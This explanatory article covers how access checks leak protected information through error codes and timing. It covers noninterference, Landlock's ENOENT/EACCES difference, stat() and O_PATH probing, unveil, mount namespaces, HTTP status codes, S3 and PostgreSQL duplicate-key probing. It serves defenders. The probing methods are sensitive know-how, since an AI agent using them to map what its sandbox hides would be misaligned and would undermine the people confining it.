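# How Error Messages and Timing Leak Protected Information in Access Control and Agent Sandboxes

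## What can a refused request reveal?

In computer security, access control determines which users and programs may read, change or run what. An organisation sets the rules in a policy, such as one that lets only the accounts department open payroll files. An access check, which is code in an operating system, database or web service, compares each request with the policy and allows or refuses it. A refusal keeps a file's contents from the requester, but it may still reveal that the file exists, because the response can differ from the one given when there is no such file. Computer scientists have written about leaks of this general kind since at least the early 1970s. These leaks also matter for AI agents, because developers often confine an agent to a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and services it can reach.

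Suppose a law firm gives a contractor's program a file tool. The policy lets the program read files in the folder `public` but not in the folder `clients`. The program requests `clients/harlow.txt` and gets "denied", then requests `clients/mercer.txt` and gets "not found". Neither request returned any of a client file's contents, but the contractor now knows that the firm has a file on Harlow and none on Mercer.

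"Denied" and "not found" are error codes, which indicate why a request failed. The equivalents are EACCES and ENOENT in Unix-like operating systems, and HTTP 403 and 404 on web servers. The observer is whoever sees the response, which could be the program, its author, an AI agent, the agent's user, or an attacker steering the agent. Protected state is any information the observer has no right to learn. For this firm, that includes whether a client's file exists. An existence oracle is a request whose response reveals whether the file exists.

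The tool gives two different answers because of the order of the steps in its code. It started as a plain file reader that looked up a name, returned "not found" if there was no such file, and otherwise read the file. When the firm later wanted an access policy, a programmer put the check after the lookup, just before the read. A request for a missing file never reaches the check, so "denied" means that the file exists but the requester may not read it, although nobody at the firm intended this.

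### Noninterference

The property that the file tool lacks has an exact definition. Take two states of the system that differ only in protected state: the Harlow file exists in one and not in the other, and everything the observer may know is the same in both. Send the same sequence of requests to each. The system has noninterference with respect to this observer if the results and errors match, for every such pair of states and every sequence of requests. In symbols, write s ~ t when the states s and t agree on all that the observer may learn, and obs(s, r) for the responses to a request sequence r that starts in state s. Noninterference requires

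obs(s, r) = obs(t, r) for every r and every pair s ~ t.

A strict form counts response time as part of the response. The same operation rarely takes exactly the same time twice, so the distributions of times must match.

The file tool fails on its first request:

| Request | Harlow file exists | Harlow file does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| `clients/harlow.txt` | denied | not found |
| `clients/mercer.txt` | not found | not found |
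| `public/notes.txt` | contents | contents |
| `public/nots.txt` (a typing error) | not found | not found |

A single row that differs is enough to break the property. Engineers can fix it with either "denied" or "not found", whichever is more convenient, as long as the tool returns the same one in both columns. The last row involves `public`, whose contents the contractor is allowed to know, so the tool can return an error with any amount of detail about a mistyped name there without breaking the property. The definition also covers requests that never mention the protected file. If the tool had a command that reported free disk space, a new file in `clients` would lower the figure, and the output would again differ between the two states.

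The term comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, who defined it by deleting commands where the version above compares states. Their system is a machine with users, commands, a function that updates the state after each command, and a function that gives what each user sees in each state. Let w be any sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who issued it, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees after w. Let purge(w, G) be the same sequence with every command from the group G struck out. Then G does not interfere with a second group G′ exactly when

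out(w, u) = out(purge(w, G), u) for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

At the law firm, G is the partners and u is the contractor. The partners create the Harlow file, and the contractor asks for it and sees "denied". If the partners' commands are removed, the contractor sees "not found" instead. Goguen and Meseguer use almost this case as their first example. If the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F do not interfere with a user, and F did not exist at the start, then the system must keep reporting to that user that F does not exist, whatever anyone has done with those commands. Unlike their formula, the comparison of two states also catches secrets that were in place before the first command, such as a file that came with the installation.

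Two assumptions in the 1982 paper limit what a proof of noninterference can show. The paper assumes that everything the system gives a user passes through the output function, so a proof covers response time only if the model includes it in the output. The paper also excludes inference from information the user is allowed to have. If an invoice in `public` names Harlow as a client, the contractor learns the secret even though noninterference still holds.

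Nine years earlier, Lampson (1973) had raised the underlying concern in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data and be sure that it would not pass the data to its owner, which he called the confinement problem. One of his examples leaks data through file-access errors alone. Many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The untrusted program opens or closes a file that it may legitimately read, and a second program, belonging to the same owner, tries to open that file for writing. An error stands for 1 and success for 0. Two more files serve as clocks, so the programs can send a stream of any length without missing a bit. Lampson suggested that the system could block this route by giving the reader a private copy, so that the writer could not tell whether anyone was reading. He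 doubted that any rigorous method would find every such route in a system of even moderate complexity.

### Side channels, covert channels and plain disclosure

In a covert channel, one party deliberately sends information to another, as Lampson's untrusted program does. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology requires "two cooperating entities" that transfer information against the security policy without exceeding their own access rights. A side channel, like the one at the law firm, has no such sender. The observer only makes requests and watches how the system behaves.

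Definitions of "side channel" vary. NIST's *side channel* entry covers inference from non-functional characteristics, such as execution time, or from coincidental effects, such as power consumption. An error code fits neither description well, because returning it is part of the program's function. *CWE-203*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses that the non-profit MITRE maintains, is broader. It covers any observable difference in timing, control flow, replies or general behaviour that exposes security-relevant state, and describes such differences as the basis of side-channel attacks. The broader sense suits refusals better, because a single lookup can produce both an error code and a delay that reveal protected information. In this sense, a side channel is any unintended route by which a system's behaviour reveals protected state.

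The same defect can create both a side channel and a covert channel. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, describes a system that assigns secrecy levels to users and files and otherwise follows UNIX conventions. A secret directory sits inside an ordinary one. A lower-level user is allowed to remove the secret directory but not to look inside it, and the UNIX command `rmdir` fails if a directory is not empty. The user can therefore find out whether the directory holds secret files by trying to remove it, which is a side channel. If a higher-level program deliberately creates and deletes a file there, each removal attempt conveys one bit to the lower level. Gligor classes this channel as noiseless because no other user can disturb the signal.

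A covert channel needs a hostile program that already has access to the secret, but it can carry anything that program can read, including the full text of a document. An attacker using a side channel just needs to be able to send requests, but learns only the facts that affect the responses. Refused requests mostly act as side channels, through which an observer learns that a file exists but nothing about its contents.

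MITRE's *CWE-209* covers error messages that contain sensitive information, so an observer needs only one message to learn it. In one observed case, a mail server revealed a password in an error message. MITRE's *CWE-204* covers messages that are harmless alone but reveal information when compared. Its example is a login page that shows one message for an incorrect password and another for an unknown username. An attacker who tries many names and watches for the incorrect-password message obtains valid usernames, which are half of what a login requires. MITRE suggests showing the same message for both failures.

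The same line of code can contain both faults. In one example under CWE-209, a program builds a file name from a username and, if the file doesn't exist, prints an error with its full path. MITRE lists the example because the error exposes the path. Even without the path, the error would appear only for usernames that have no file, so it would still be an existence oracle, which a developer who reviews error texts for secrets will miss.

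### How much one answer gives away

Information theory measures a leak by how uncertain the observer was beforehand. Suppose the observer believes that a name exists with probability p, and the response settles the question. The probe then yields, on average, the entropy of the answer:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

If a name is equally likely to exist or not, p is 0.5 and the probe reveals 1 bit on average, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer. If only one name in a hundred exists, the average, H(0.01), is about 0.08 bit. In that case, an unlikely "denied" reveals about 6.6 bits, while the expected "not found" reveals about 0.014.

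Small leaks add up when a program sends the requests. Ten thousand independent guesses at 0.08 bit each reveal about 808 bits, some 664 of which come from the roughly 100 guesses that are hits. At a hundred requests a second, the search takes less than two minutes and gives the observer a list of about a hundred real names.

The figure of 808 depends on the guesses being independent. If the firm numbers its files in sequence, a hit on number 412 makes a hit on 411 likely, so the total falls. Repeating a question reveals nothing more if the first answer settled it. Suppose instead that the error is always the same, but the response time lets the observer guess correctly nine times in ten on a question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. One probe then yields 1 − H(0.9), or about 0.53 bit, and repeating it yields more if the noise varies between attempts. Lampson made the corresponding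 point about willing senders: a suitable code gets the message through reliably if the sender has any effect at all on the system's performance, although the rate may be very low.

### When existence is worth protecting

The number of bits leaked measures the uncertainty removed but not the harm done. For a law firm or a clinic, a file's name may be most of the secret, since a file called `harlow.txt` in the clients folder shows that Harlow has sought advice. A folder that bears the code name of an unannounced product, or the name of a company the owner is thinking of buying, reveals a plan even if its contents stay hidden. The installation folder of a security product shows an attacker which defences to prepare for.

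In other cases, learning that something exists reveals little. Every installation of a given operating system has many of the same files, so an observer who probes for one of them already knows the answer, and the entropy is zero. The same is true of names the owner has published. Blind probing for long random identifiers also yields practically nothing, because nobody can guess a name made of 128 random bits. But an observer who found such a name in an old log or a forwarded link can still use the oracle to check whether the record exists.

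Whoever writes the policy must therefore decide whether a resource's existence is protected, since the code can't determine this. On many shared computers, users can list the names of files they may not open, so a "denied" response reveals nothing new. Goguen and Meseguer separate the policy from the system for a similar reason, because organisations have different security needs and a system's security can be assessed only after someone has stated what it must keep from whom. In practice, this statement is often missing. For example, the rule "the program may not read `clients`" doesn't specify whether the program may learn what `clients` contains.

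### The pattern behind the leaks

The responses from the file tool, `rmdir` and the login page depend on protected state because the code checked that state before or during the refusal. The file tool looked up the name, `rmdir` looked for remaining entries, and the login page looked up the username. If code refuses a request without checking protected state, even indirectly, neither its error code nor its timing can depend on that state. Checking the state does not always cause a leak, since later code can still return the same response in every case.

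Checks added to existing code are prone to the fault because the older code already reads the state and returns its own errors, which other programs rely on. Gligor compares UNIX with Multics, an earlier operating system where the channel would not arise because users could remove a directory that still had files in it. The designers of a secure version of UNIX could close the channel only by changing what `rmdir` does, which Gligor considers undesirable because user programs may depend on the old rule. The same problem can occur wherever a newer check is added to an older lookup, as in Linux file sandboxes, web services that choose between 403 and 404, and tool wrappers, the code between an AI agent and an existing API.

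Such leaks can also arise without retrofitting. Nothing in the login example suggests that anyone added the password check later, and MITRE notes that such a discrepancy may be a bug or a deliberate design, since the more specific message helps honest users. Moving the check to the front does not always fix the problem. It works for the law firm because the policy depends only on the folder in the request, so the tool can refuse everything in `clients` before it looks at the disk. But if the policy let each lawyer read only the files of his or her own clients, and the lawyer's name were stored inside each file, the tool would have to find the file before it could decide. The check would then have to consult protected state, and whether it leaked anything would depend on how the code handled a missing file.

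## How does a file sandbox reveal files it refuses to open?

A Linux program opens a file by passing its name to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel translates the name into a file one directory at a time, a process called path lookup. Some sandboxes run their access checks only after path lookup has finished.

Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, is one such sandbox. Any program can use it, without administrator rights, to restrict itself and the programs it later starts. In the kernel's documentation, *Landlock*, Salaün (2026) explains that a developer lists the kinds of access to control, such as reading files or listing directories, and then adds rules that allow them in particular places. Landlock refuses every other access of those kinds. A program can add restrictions later but can't remove any, which makes Landlock suitable for commands whose behaviour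 the user can't predict, including those that coding agents run.

### From a file name to an error code

Suppose the law firm runs the contractor's program under Landlock. Apart from some system directories, the rules let it read only `/srv/public`. The program calls `open()` to read `/srv/clients/harlow.txt`, and the kernel takes these steps:

1. Starting at the top of the directory tree, it checks that the process may search the current directory, finds the next name there and moves on. If the name is a symbolic link, which points to another path, the kernel follows it.
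2. It looks for `harlow.txt` in `clients`. If there is no such entry, the call ends with ENOENT, unless the program also asked to create the file.
3. If the entry exists, the kernel checks the file's ordinary permissions, which determine whether its owner, its group and everyone else may read it. If they forbid reading, the call ends with EACCES.
4. The kernel reaches a hook, a fixed point at which it calls any security modules that the system has enabled. Landlock's function works out which right the request needs, then climbs from the file through its parent directories and collects the rules that apply. If they don't grant the right, it returns EACCES.

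A request for the missing `mercer.txt` ends at step 2, so Landlock's function never runs. In the Linux kernel's *Landlock* source code, that function takes an open file as its argument, and the kernel has none to pass when the file doesn't exist.

Requests for a protected file and a missing one both fail with EACCES if the program asks the kernel to create the file when it is missing. For the missing file, the kernel calls a different hook, where Landlock checks for the right to create files in the parent directory. But a program can still test names by leaving out the request to create.

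Noack (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 0/5] landlock*, a mailing-list thread about a proposed Landlock feature, demonstrated the leak with three commands. Noack, a Landlock developer, ran them in a directory containing `foobar.txt`, under rules that allowed reading only in `/proc`, `/usr`, `/bin` and `/etc`. Both `ls` and `cat foobar.txt` failed with "Permission denied", but `cat nonexistent.txt` failed with "No such file or directory". A program under these rules could therefore check whether a file with a guessed name existed, even though it could neither list the directory nor read its files. Noack's message gives the code for a missing file as EEXIST, which means that a file already exists, but his transcript shows the text for ENOENT.

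### Searching a directory and listing it

Under traditional Unix permissions, read permission on a directory lets a process list the names in it, while search permission lets the process use a name it already knows. A process with only search permission can't list the names but can test them one by one. Landlock's READ_DIR right covers opening a directory and listing its contents, so a process without that right also can't list names but can still test them.

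If the process lacks search permission on `clients`, this leak disappears. The kernel checks search permission in step 1, before it looks up the next name, so requests for `harlow.txt` and `mercer.txt` both fail with EACCES. The response doesn't depend on what `clients` contains, as noninterference requires.

This doesn't solve the firm's problem, because ordinary permissions apply to user accounts, and a sandboxed program usually runs under the account of whoever started it. If a lawyer removed her own search permission on `clients`, both she and the program would lose access. The program could also restore the permission if her account owned the directory, since Landlock doesn't restrict `chmod()`, the call that changes permissions.

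### Why a different error code would not be enough

The obvious repair, having Landlock return ENOENT whenever it refuses to open a file, might not be enough. Mickaël Salaün, Landlock's original author, doubted that error codes were the real cause and told Noack in the same thread that the cause was Landlock's inability to restrict path lookup (Salaün, 2026). He added that there were several ways to infer a file's presence, and that they also worked under AppArmor and TOMOYO, two other Linux security modules whose policies refer to files by path.

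The current documentation bears him out. As of October 2026, it warns that Landlock can't restrict some actions available through nine families of system calls:

- `chdir` changes the working directory, `stat` returns a file's size, owner and timestamps, and `access` checks what the ordinary permissions allow.
- `chmod`, `chown`, `setxattr` and `utime` change a file's permissions, owner, extended attributes and timestamps.
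- `flock` and `fcntl` lock a file or change settings on one that the program has already opened.

The contractor's program could call `stat()` on `harlow.txt` without trying to open it. The call succeeds if the file exists and fails with ENOENT if it doesn't, whatever code Landlock returns from `open()`. It also returns the file's size and modification time, from which the contractor could learn that someone had added several pages to the Harlow file the previous evening.

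Another route is to call `open()` with the O_PATH flag, which returns a handle that identifies a location but gives no access to the contents. Nainar (2022), in *Landlock and O_PATH*, restricted thirteen kinds of access with no exceptions and found that a program could still open a directory under `/home` this way. According to a comment in Landlock's source code, such a request may need no access right, and handling it is left to a future version.

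Salaün agreed with Nainar that O_PATH could serve as an oracle. He said Landlock was meant to protect the data in files, but that it would be good to protect metadata too, such as whether a path exists. He suggested a new right, LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_WALK, to cover O_PATH, `chdir` and other ways of traversing paths. Two years later, Ali Polatel reported that a shell under Landlock could move into `/tmp` even though the rules didn't let it list the directory. Salaün (2024) called this "neither a bug nor a feature" but a known limitation, and acknowledged that tools built on Landlock might mislead users into thinking such access was blocked. The October 2026 documentation lists seventeen file-system rights, and none controls walking a path.

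### Checking during the lookup

SELinux, another Linux security module, can prevent the leak because it checks earlier. It uses labels on files and directories, and its policy defines what each program may do to objects with a given label. When path lookup enters a directory, the kernel calls a hook with the directory's inode (the kernel's record of a file or directory, independent of any name), and SELinux decides whether the process may search there. If it refuses, the lookup fails with EACCES before the kernel looks for the next name.

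The protection depends on whether the policy blocks searching the directory or only reading the files in it. If the policy lets the program search `clients` but not read files labeled "confidential", the kernel will find `harlow.txt` before SELinux refuses access, while a missing name will again return ENOENT.

Landlock's developers have discussed a similar control over path lookup. Noack wrote that it would be enough for anyone who only wants to limit which directories a program can see. He considered it one of the more difficult requests because it needed a new hook inside path lookup. So much of the system depends on lookup that the developers would have to keep the hook's overhead low. When Demi Marie Obenour, another participant, pointed out that SELinux could already restrict directory searches, Noack replied that the feature might be more feasible than he had thought.

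Salaün explained that Landlock could not directly copy SELinux, which can read its policy labels from extended attributes stored with the files. Landlock can't rely on those attributes because it has to work for programs without special privileges. Obenour then suggested a separate table of rules keyed by each inode's memory address. Salaün objected that an inode was not enough. A Landlock rule covers a directory and everything below it, so the check needs the file's position in the hierarchy, and most inode hooks run where the kernel has no path information. He urged caution about the speed and complexity of the kernel's file-system code, and invited Obenour to test an implementation.

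The performance concern is easy to illustrate. Landlock already climbs towards the top of the tree when a program opens a file, which takes about n steps for a file n levels deep. If it repeated the climb at every directory on the way down, the total could reach

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 steps,

or 55 instead of 10 for a file ten levels deep. A better design would carry the result from each directory to the next. Obenour proposed something close to this when she asked whether Landlock could update its state as the kernel resolved the path, but the lack of path information at the hooks stands in the way. Neither Noack nor Salaün gave a measured slowdown, so their objection is a judgement about risk in a heavily used part of the kernel.

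Even if the developers solve this, existing sandboxes will keep revealing file names until their own developers update them. Salaün told Nainar that the meaning of a Landlock flag would not change over time, because a kernel update should not break a working program. He later added tests to keep the treatment of O_PATH fixed. Control over path lookup would therefore be a new right that programs would have to request.

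### Error codes that Landlock chooses

In the examples so far, the kernel's older code produces ENOENT and Landlock produces EACCES. When a program moves or links a file, Landlock's own code can return either. For a move between directories, it proceeds in this order:

1. It returns ENOENT if the file to be moved does not exist.
2. It returns EACCES if the rules forbid removing the file from its old directory or creating it in the new one.
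3. It returns EXDEV if the rules allow both but forbid the move itself, for example because the program would gain new rights over the file in its new location.

EXDEV normally means that the two paths are on different file systems, and a program such as `mv` responds by copying the file and deleting the original. According to a comment in the source, EACCES takes priority over EXDEV because a program can give up after EACCES, when there is no way to complete the operation, but can try a manual copy after EXDEV. This order helps legitimate programs, but it also lets a program use a move to find out whether a file exists. Moving `harlow.txt`, which exists, out of `clients` fails with EACCES, while moving `mercer.txt`, which doesn't, fails with ENOENT.

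Landlock's developers treat these error codes as part of the interface that programs depend on. In one Linux kernel commit message, they warn that a change to Landlock's rules for moving and linking files may turn some EXDEV errors into EACCES. Landlock also lets through certain commands that make no sense for devices, so that the kernel's standard code returns a more conventional error than EACCES.

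Sometimes the right a request needs depends on whether a file exists. The `creat()` call makes a new file or empties an existing one, and Landlock requires the right to truncate only if the file already exists. Suppose the firm lets a program create and write files in a drop box but not truncate them. Its `creat()` call succeeds for an unused name and fails for a taken one. This probing is easy to notice because every wrong guess creates a new file.

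The new feature in Noack's thread concerned Unix sockets, which let programs on the same machine communicate and can have a file name as their address. Landlock now has a right for connecting to them, and it returns EACCES when it refuses a connection, to match the other file-system rights. Landlock's rules for internet connections avoid the existence problem because they use port numbers, which the kernel can check against the rules without finding out whether any service is listening.

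Landlock's developers also rejected a feature because it would leak the sandbox's policy. A program can be under several layers of rules, some imposed by the program that started it. Moving a file may appear to give the program a new right but be harmless because an outer layer denies that right anyway. Landlock could allow such moves, but according to a comment in its tests, the program could then infer most of the restrictions on it from which moves succeeded and which failed. Landlock therefore always refuses them, so the result doesn't depend on the outer layers' rules.

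### OpenBSD's unveil

OpenBSD, another Unix-like system, instead hides files outside the policy. According to the manual page for *unveil*, a program's first call to `unveil()` leaves only the path it names visible. Later calls can add paths, each with permission to read, write, execute, or create and remove files. The program should then lock the list.

If a program tries to open a path outside its list of allowed paths, OpenBSD returns ENOENT. If the path is listed but the program requests a kind of access the list doesn't permit, OpenBSD returns EACCES. With `/srv/public` open for reading only, requests for `harlow.txt` and `mercer.txt` in `clients` both fail with ENOENT, while an attempt to write to `/srv/public/notes.txt` fails with EACCES. EACCES reveals little because it applies only to paths the developer chose to make visible.

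OpenBSD's developers chose the two error codes for compatibility. In slides about unveil, they recalled seeing early on that programs needed the distinction to behave normally. They contrasted unveil with `pledge()`, another OpenBSD restriction, which kills a program that breaks it. A program under unveil keeps running, so its behaviour depends on the errors it receives. For example, a program that looks for an optional settings file will usually carry on after ENOENT but may stop after EACCES. Compatibility was the reason not to close the channel in Gligor's `rmdir` example, but in OpenBSD, ENOENT both suits existing programs and hides the file.

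The need for compatibility also weakened the first version of unveil. Some library functions, such as `realpath()`, find a file's full path by calling `stat()` on each directory along the way. According to OpenBSD's 2018 slides, unveil therefore let programs call `stat()` and `access()` on every directory above an unveiled path. A program that unveiled `/home/beck/Downloads` could also make these calls on `/`, `/home` and `/home/beck`.

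The program already knew those directories existed because their names were in the path. But a directory's modification time changes when someone adds or removes an entry, and on traditional Unix file systems its link count reveals how many subdirectories it has. By calling `stat()` on `/home`, the program could learn roughly how many users had home directories there. According to later OpenBSD slides, version 6.5 no longer allows `stat()` and `access()` on these intermediate directories.

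This protection has two limits. Until a program locks its list, it can call `unveil()` on any path, and the call returns ENOENT if a directory in that path does not exist. Hostile code that ran before the lock could use the call to test directory names or unveil the files it wanted. A program started with `execve()` also begins without the restrictions, whereas Landlock's rules carry over. Unveil is mainly for developers protecting their own programs, and its manual warns that removing parts of the file system from arbitrary programs is dangerous.

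### Leaving files out of view

On Linux, a sandbox can use a mount namespace to hide files from other people's programs. The namespace determines which file systems a process can reach and where they appear in the directory tree. The firm could start the contractor's program in a namespace that contains `/srv/public` and the necessary system directories but not `/srv/clients`. Any call that looks up a path below `/srv/clients`, including `stat()`, `chdir()` and `open()` with O_PATH, would then fail with ENOENT because the lookup would find no entry called `clients`.

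With a mount namespace, the error can't depend on the contents of `clients`, because the kernel never reaches the directory. Obenour wanted this level of isolation from Landlock, and Tingmao Wang, another participant in the thread, replied that Landlock would need control over path lookup to provide it.

The result depends on how the sandbox builds the view. If the firm makes all of `/srv` visible and mounts an empty directory over `clients`, the client files disappear but the name `clients` remains. The sandbox must also stop the program from removing the mount, which would uncover the files beneath. Landlock can help because it stops a program under file-system restrictions from changing any mounts. Other shared resources, such as the free disk space in the earlier example, can still leak information. The kernel's list of mounts, which a process can read through `/proc`, may also show where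 a visible directory sits in its original file system.

A mount namespace is harder to set up than a Landlock rule. Creating one requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a broad administrative privilege. An ordinary program can get this privilege by first creating a user namespace, where it holds every such privilege. According to Landlock's documentation, this can expose more of the kernel to attack, and Landlock has been able to restrict the creation of user namespaces since version 12 of its interface. A sandbox can create the namespaces before it starts the untrusted program and then use Landlock to forbid new ones.

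### File metadata in the macOS sandbox

macOS has had a similar problem with metadata. *Sandbox Doesn't Protect Files From stat()* (Tsai, 2020) quotes a disclosure by the developer Jeff Johnson, who found that an application could use the `ls` command to read metadata in protected directories. This bypassed both the application sandbox and Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), the system that limits access to private data. The application couldn't list the directory, but it could call `stat()` on a path it had guessed.

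Johnson's example was a directory where Safari named files after websites the user had visited. An application could try the name for a particular site and learn whether the user had been there and when the file was last modified. Johnson wrote that he had reported this to Apple almost a year earlier. Griffith (2020), in *Disclosure*, reproduces his statement that the problem remained in the latest public versions of three macOS releases.

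Michael Tsai had come across the same behaviour while fixing a bug. His code assumed that if it could detect a file in a protected folder, the user had granted it full disk access. Apple's documentation for the relevant function was unclear. It said that the sandbox did not restrict which paths an application could pass to it, but also that the function returned NO for an inaccessible file. A commenter on Tsai's post suggested that TCC blocked reading the files' data but not their metadata.

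Apple's sandbox can control access to a file's metadata separately from its contents. *sandbox fstat* (2024), a test for Apple's macOS kernel, applies a profile that denies `file-read-metadata` for an existing file. It checks that `stat()` fails with EPERM ("operation not permitted") and that a program can't get the metadata by opening the file for writing and querying the open file. *sandboxing on macos* explains that developers can apply such profiles themselves or use the App Sandbox, a predefined policy. Blocking `stat()` hides a file's size and dates, but if missing files still return ENOENT ("no such file or directory"), an EPERM error reveals that the file exists. Apple's test does not include a missing file, so it doesn't show whether this leak occurs.

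Apple has since treated at least one existence leak as a security flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-24249* (2025) describes a flaw that could let an application check whether any path on the file system existed. Apple fixed it with more sandbox restrictions in macOS 15.4 and in updates to two older versions. It is unclear whether this was the problem Johnson had reported. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Sequoia 15.4* (2025) lists another flaw, in the AirDrop file-sharing feature, that could let an application read arbitrary file metadata.

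The table below compares the responses. Except where it names another call, the program is trying to open a file for reading.

| Mechanism | Missing file | Existing but forbidden file |
|---|---|---|
| Directory without search permission | EACCES | EACCES |
| Searchable directory, unreadable file | ENOENT | EACCES |
| Landlock | ENOENT | EACCES |
| Landlock, `stat()` or O_PATH | ENOENT | success |
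| AppArmor or TOMOYO | ENOENT | EACCES |
| SELinux, policy forbids searching the directory | EACCES | EACCES |
| SELinux, policy forbids only the file | ENOENT | EACCES |
| OpenBSD unveil, path outside the list | ENOENT | ENOENT |
| Mount namespace without the directory | ENOENT | ENOENT |
| macOS sandbox as Johnson described it, `stat()` | ENOENT | success |
| macOS profile that denies metadata, `stat()` | not covered by Apple's test | EPERM |

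## How do services and databases reveal records they refuse to return?

A web service can leak in the same way as the law firm's file tool. Suppose the firm keeps a record of each matter (a piece of work for a client) on an internal web service and lets each lawyer read only her own. A request for `/matters/412` goes to a handler, the code that answers requests of that type, which takes three steps:

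1. It loads record 412 from the database and returns 404 if there isn't one.
2. It compares the owner named in the record with the lawyer who sent the request, and returns 403 if they differ.
3. It returns the record.

A lawyer who requests every number from 1 to 1,000 gets 403 for each matter that belongs to a colleague and 404 for each unused number. The handler can't check access first because the owner's name is in the record. The older code here is the database lookup in step 1, which was all the handler needed before the firm had ownership rules.

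### What the HTTP codes mean

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard, defines the three status codes that matter most for refusals. A 401 means the request lacks valid credentials, and the response must include a challenge that tells the client how to authenticate. A 403 means the server understood the request but refuses to fulfil it. A 404 means the server either did not find the resource or is "not willing to disclose that one exists".

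The standard explicitly allows a server to hide a forbidden resource by returning 404 instead of 403, but does not require this. The firm could change the code in step 2 to 404, but the rest of the response would also have to match the one for a missing resource. If the handler writes "No such matter" in one case and "Not found" in the other, or adds a header in only one of them, the existence oracle remains.

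If a handler looks for a record before it asks for credentials, anyone who can reach the server can learn whether the record exists without logging in, because the server returns 401 if it does and 404 if it doesn't. Asking for credentials first produces a 401 in both cases, but it still shows that the server has something to protect.

A server can hide even that by never sending 401, provided the client offers its credentials unprompted. Schinazi, Oliver and Hoyland point out in *The Concealed HTTP Authentication Scheme* that this doesn't work for ordinary cryptographic signatures. The client has to sign a fresh value so that an attacker can't reuse an old signature, and a server that sent this value would reveal that it accepts authentication. In their scheme, the client and server derive the value from the encrypted connection they already share.

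Even if a developer replaces every 403, other HTTP codes can reveal a record. A server sends a 405 when a resource doesn't support the requested method, such as DELETE, and the response must list the methods the resource does support. A 410 means that the resource used to exist. A server sends a 416 when it rejects a request for part of a file, and the response should include the file's current length. If the server checks the requested range before it checks access, it may reveal the size of a document the observer can't read.

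### GitHub and Amazon S3

According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API*, a request for a private resource without proper authentication gets a 404 instead of a 403, to avoid confirming that a private repository exists. GitHub also returns 404 where the HTTP standard provides for 405, so an unsupported method looks like a missing resource.

Using a 404 to hide repositories makes errors harder for legitimate developers to diagnose. A 404 from GitHub can mean that the repository doesn't exist, that the access token has expired or lacks a permission, or that the address ends in a slash. GitHub's guide has separate checklists for six types of token to help developers who get a 404 for something they know exists. Some GitHub errors are more specific. "Resource not accessible by integration" means that an app's token has insufficient permissions, and a response header can list the permissions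 needed. This error is harmless for a repository that the token can already see, but returning it for a hidden repository would reveal that the repository exists.

Amazon S3, a storage service that keeps files as objects in containers called buckets, bases its answer on what the requester may already learn. According to AWS's *GetObject*, a request for a missing object returns 404 if the requester has permission to list the bucket and 403 otherwise. Combined with the ordinary 403 for a forbidden object, this produces the following responses:

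| Requester's permissions | Missing object | Existing object |
|---|---|---|
| List the bucket, but not read the object | 404 | 403 |
| Neither | 403 | 403 |
| Read the object, but not list the bucket | 403 | contents |

In the first row, the response depends on whether the object exists, but a requester who can list the bucket can already see every name in it. In the second row, the response is the same whether or not the object exists. The third row resembles a Unix directory with search permission but no read permission, because a requester can test guessed names, although each correct guess returns an object they are allowed to read.

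This rule gives permitted observers a useful error and everyone else a uniform denial, but it confuses people who don't know about it. A program that has permission to read objects but not list them gets "Access Denied" for a mistyped name, so its developer may look for a fault in the permissions. AWS explains in *Why does S3 return 403 instead of 404 when the object doesn't exist* that S3 does this to prevent information leakage.

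JFrog, whose platform stores software packages, chose the opposite default. According to JFrog's *Hide Existence of Unauthorized Resources*, the platform normally indicates that a protected resource exists by returning 401 for anonymous requests and 403 for users who lack permission. An administrator can choose to return 404 instead of 403, for the whole platform or for particular repositories. A tool wrapper that passes on these services' codes will therefore leak more from some services than from others.

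### Filtering rows in the database

The firm could fix its handler by querying the database for a record that has number 412 and belongs to the lawyer making the request. If the record is missing or belongs to someone else, the query returns no rows and the handler returns 404 without loading a forbidden record. But every handler has to include the ownership condition, and a programmer may forget it.

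Row-level security moves the condition into the database, which applies it to each query automatically. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* describes per-table rules that restrict which rows a user can read, insert, update or delete. SQL Server has had a similar feature since SQL Server 2016. Microsoft's *Row-level security* recommends it because the restriction then applies no matter which application sends the query.

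In PostgreSQL, the firm could write:

```sql
CREATE TABLE matters (
  client text PRIMARY KEY,
  lawyer text NOT NULL,
  fee    integer
);
ALTER TABLE matters ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_matters ON matters
  USING (lawyer = current_user);
```

Suppose a lawyer called Ben acts for Harlow, nobody acts for Mercer, and the firm lets its lawyers read and add rows. When his colleague Ana searches for either name, she gets an empty result with no error, because the filter makes a hidden row look exactly like a missing one when she reads the table. If she also had the right to update rows and tried to change the whole table, PostgreSQL would update only her own rows and silently skip the rest.

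### Duplicate keys

The `client` column is the table's primary key, so no two rows may have the same value in it. Ana can use this rule to look for hidden rows:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO matters VALUES ('Harlow', 'ana', 0);
ROLLBACK;
```

PostgreSQL checks the new row against the policy, and the row passes because it names Ana as the lawyer. PostgreSQL then looks for "Harlow" in the index that enforces the primary key. The index covers every row, including Ben's, so the insertion fails with a duplicate-key error. The same commands with "Mercer" succeed, and `ROLLBACK` removes the new row, so Ana can test thousands of names without leaving any behind.

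A foreign key, which requires a value in one table to exist in another, gives the opposite signal. Suppose the firm has a table of invoices, each of which must name a client in `matters`. If Ana adds an invoice for Harlow, PostgreSQL accepts it because Ben's row exists, but it rejects an invoice for Mercer because no row names that client.

| Ana's request | Ben has a Harlow matter | Nobody has a Harlow matter |
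|---|---|---|
| Search for Harlow | no rows | no rows |
| Insert a matter for Harlow | duplicate-key error | success |
| Insert an invoice for Harlow | success | foreign-key error |

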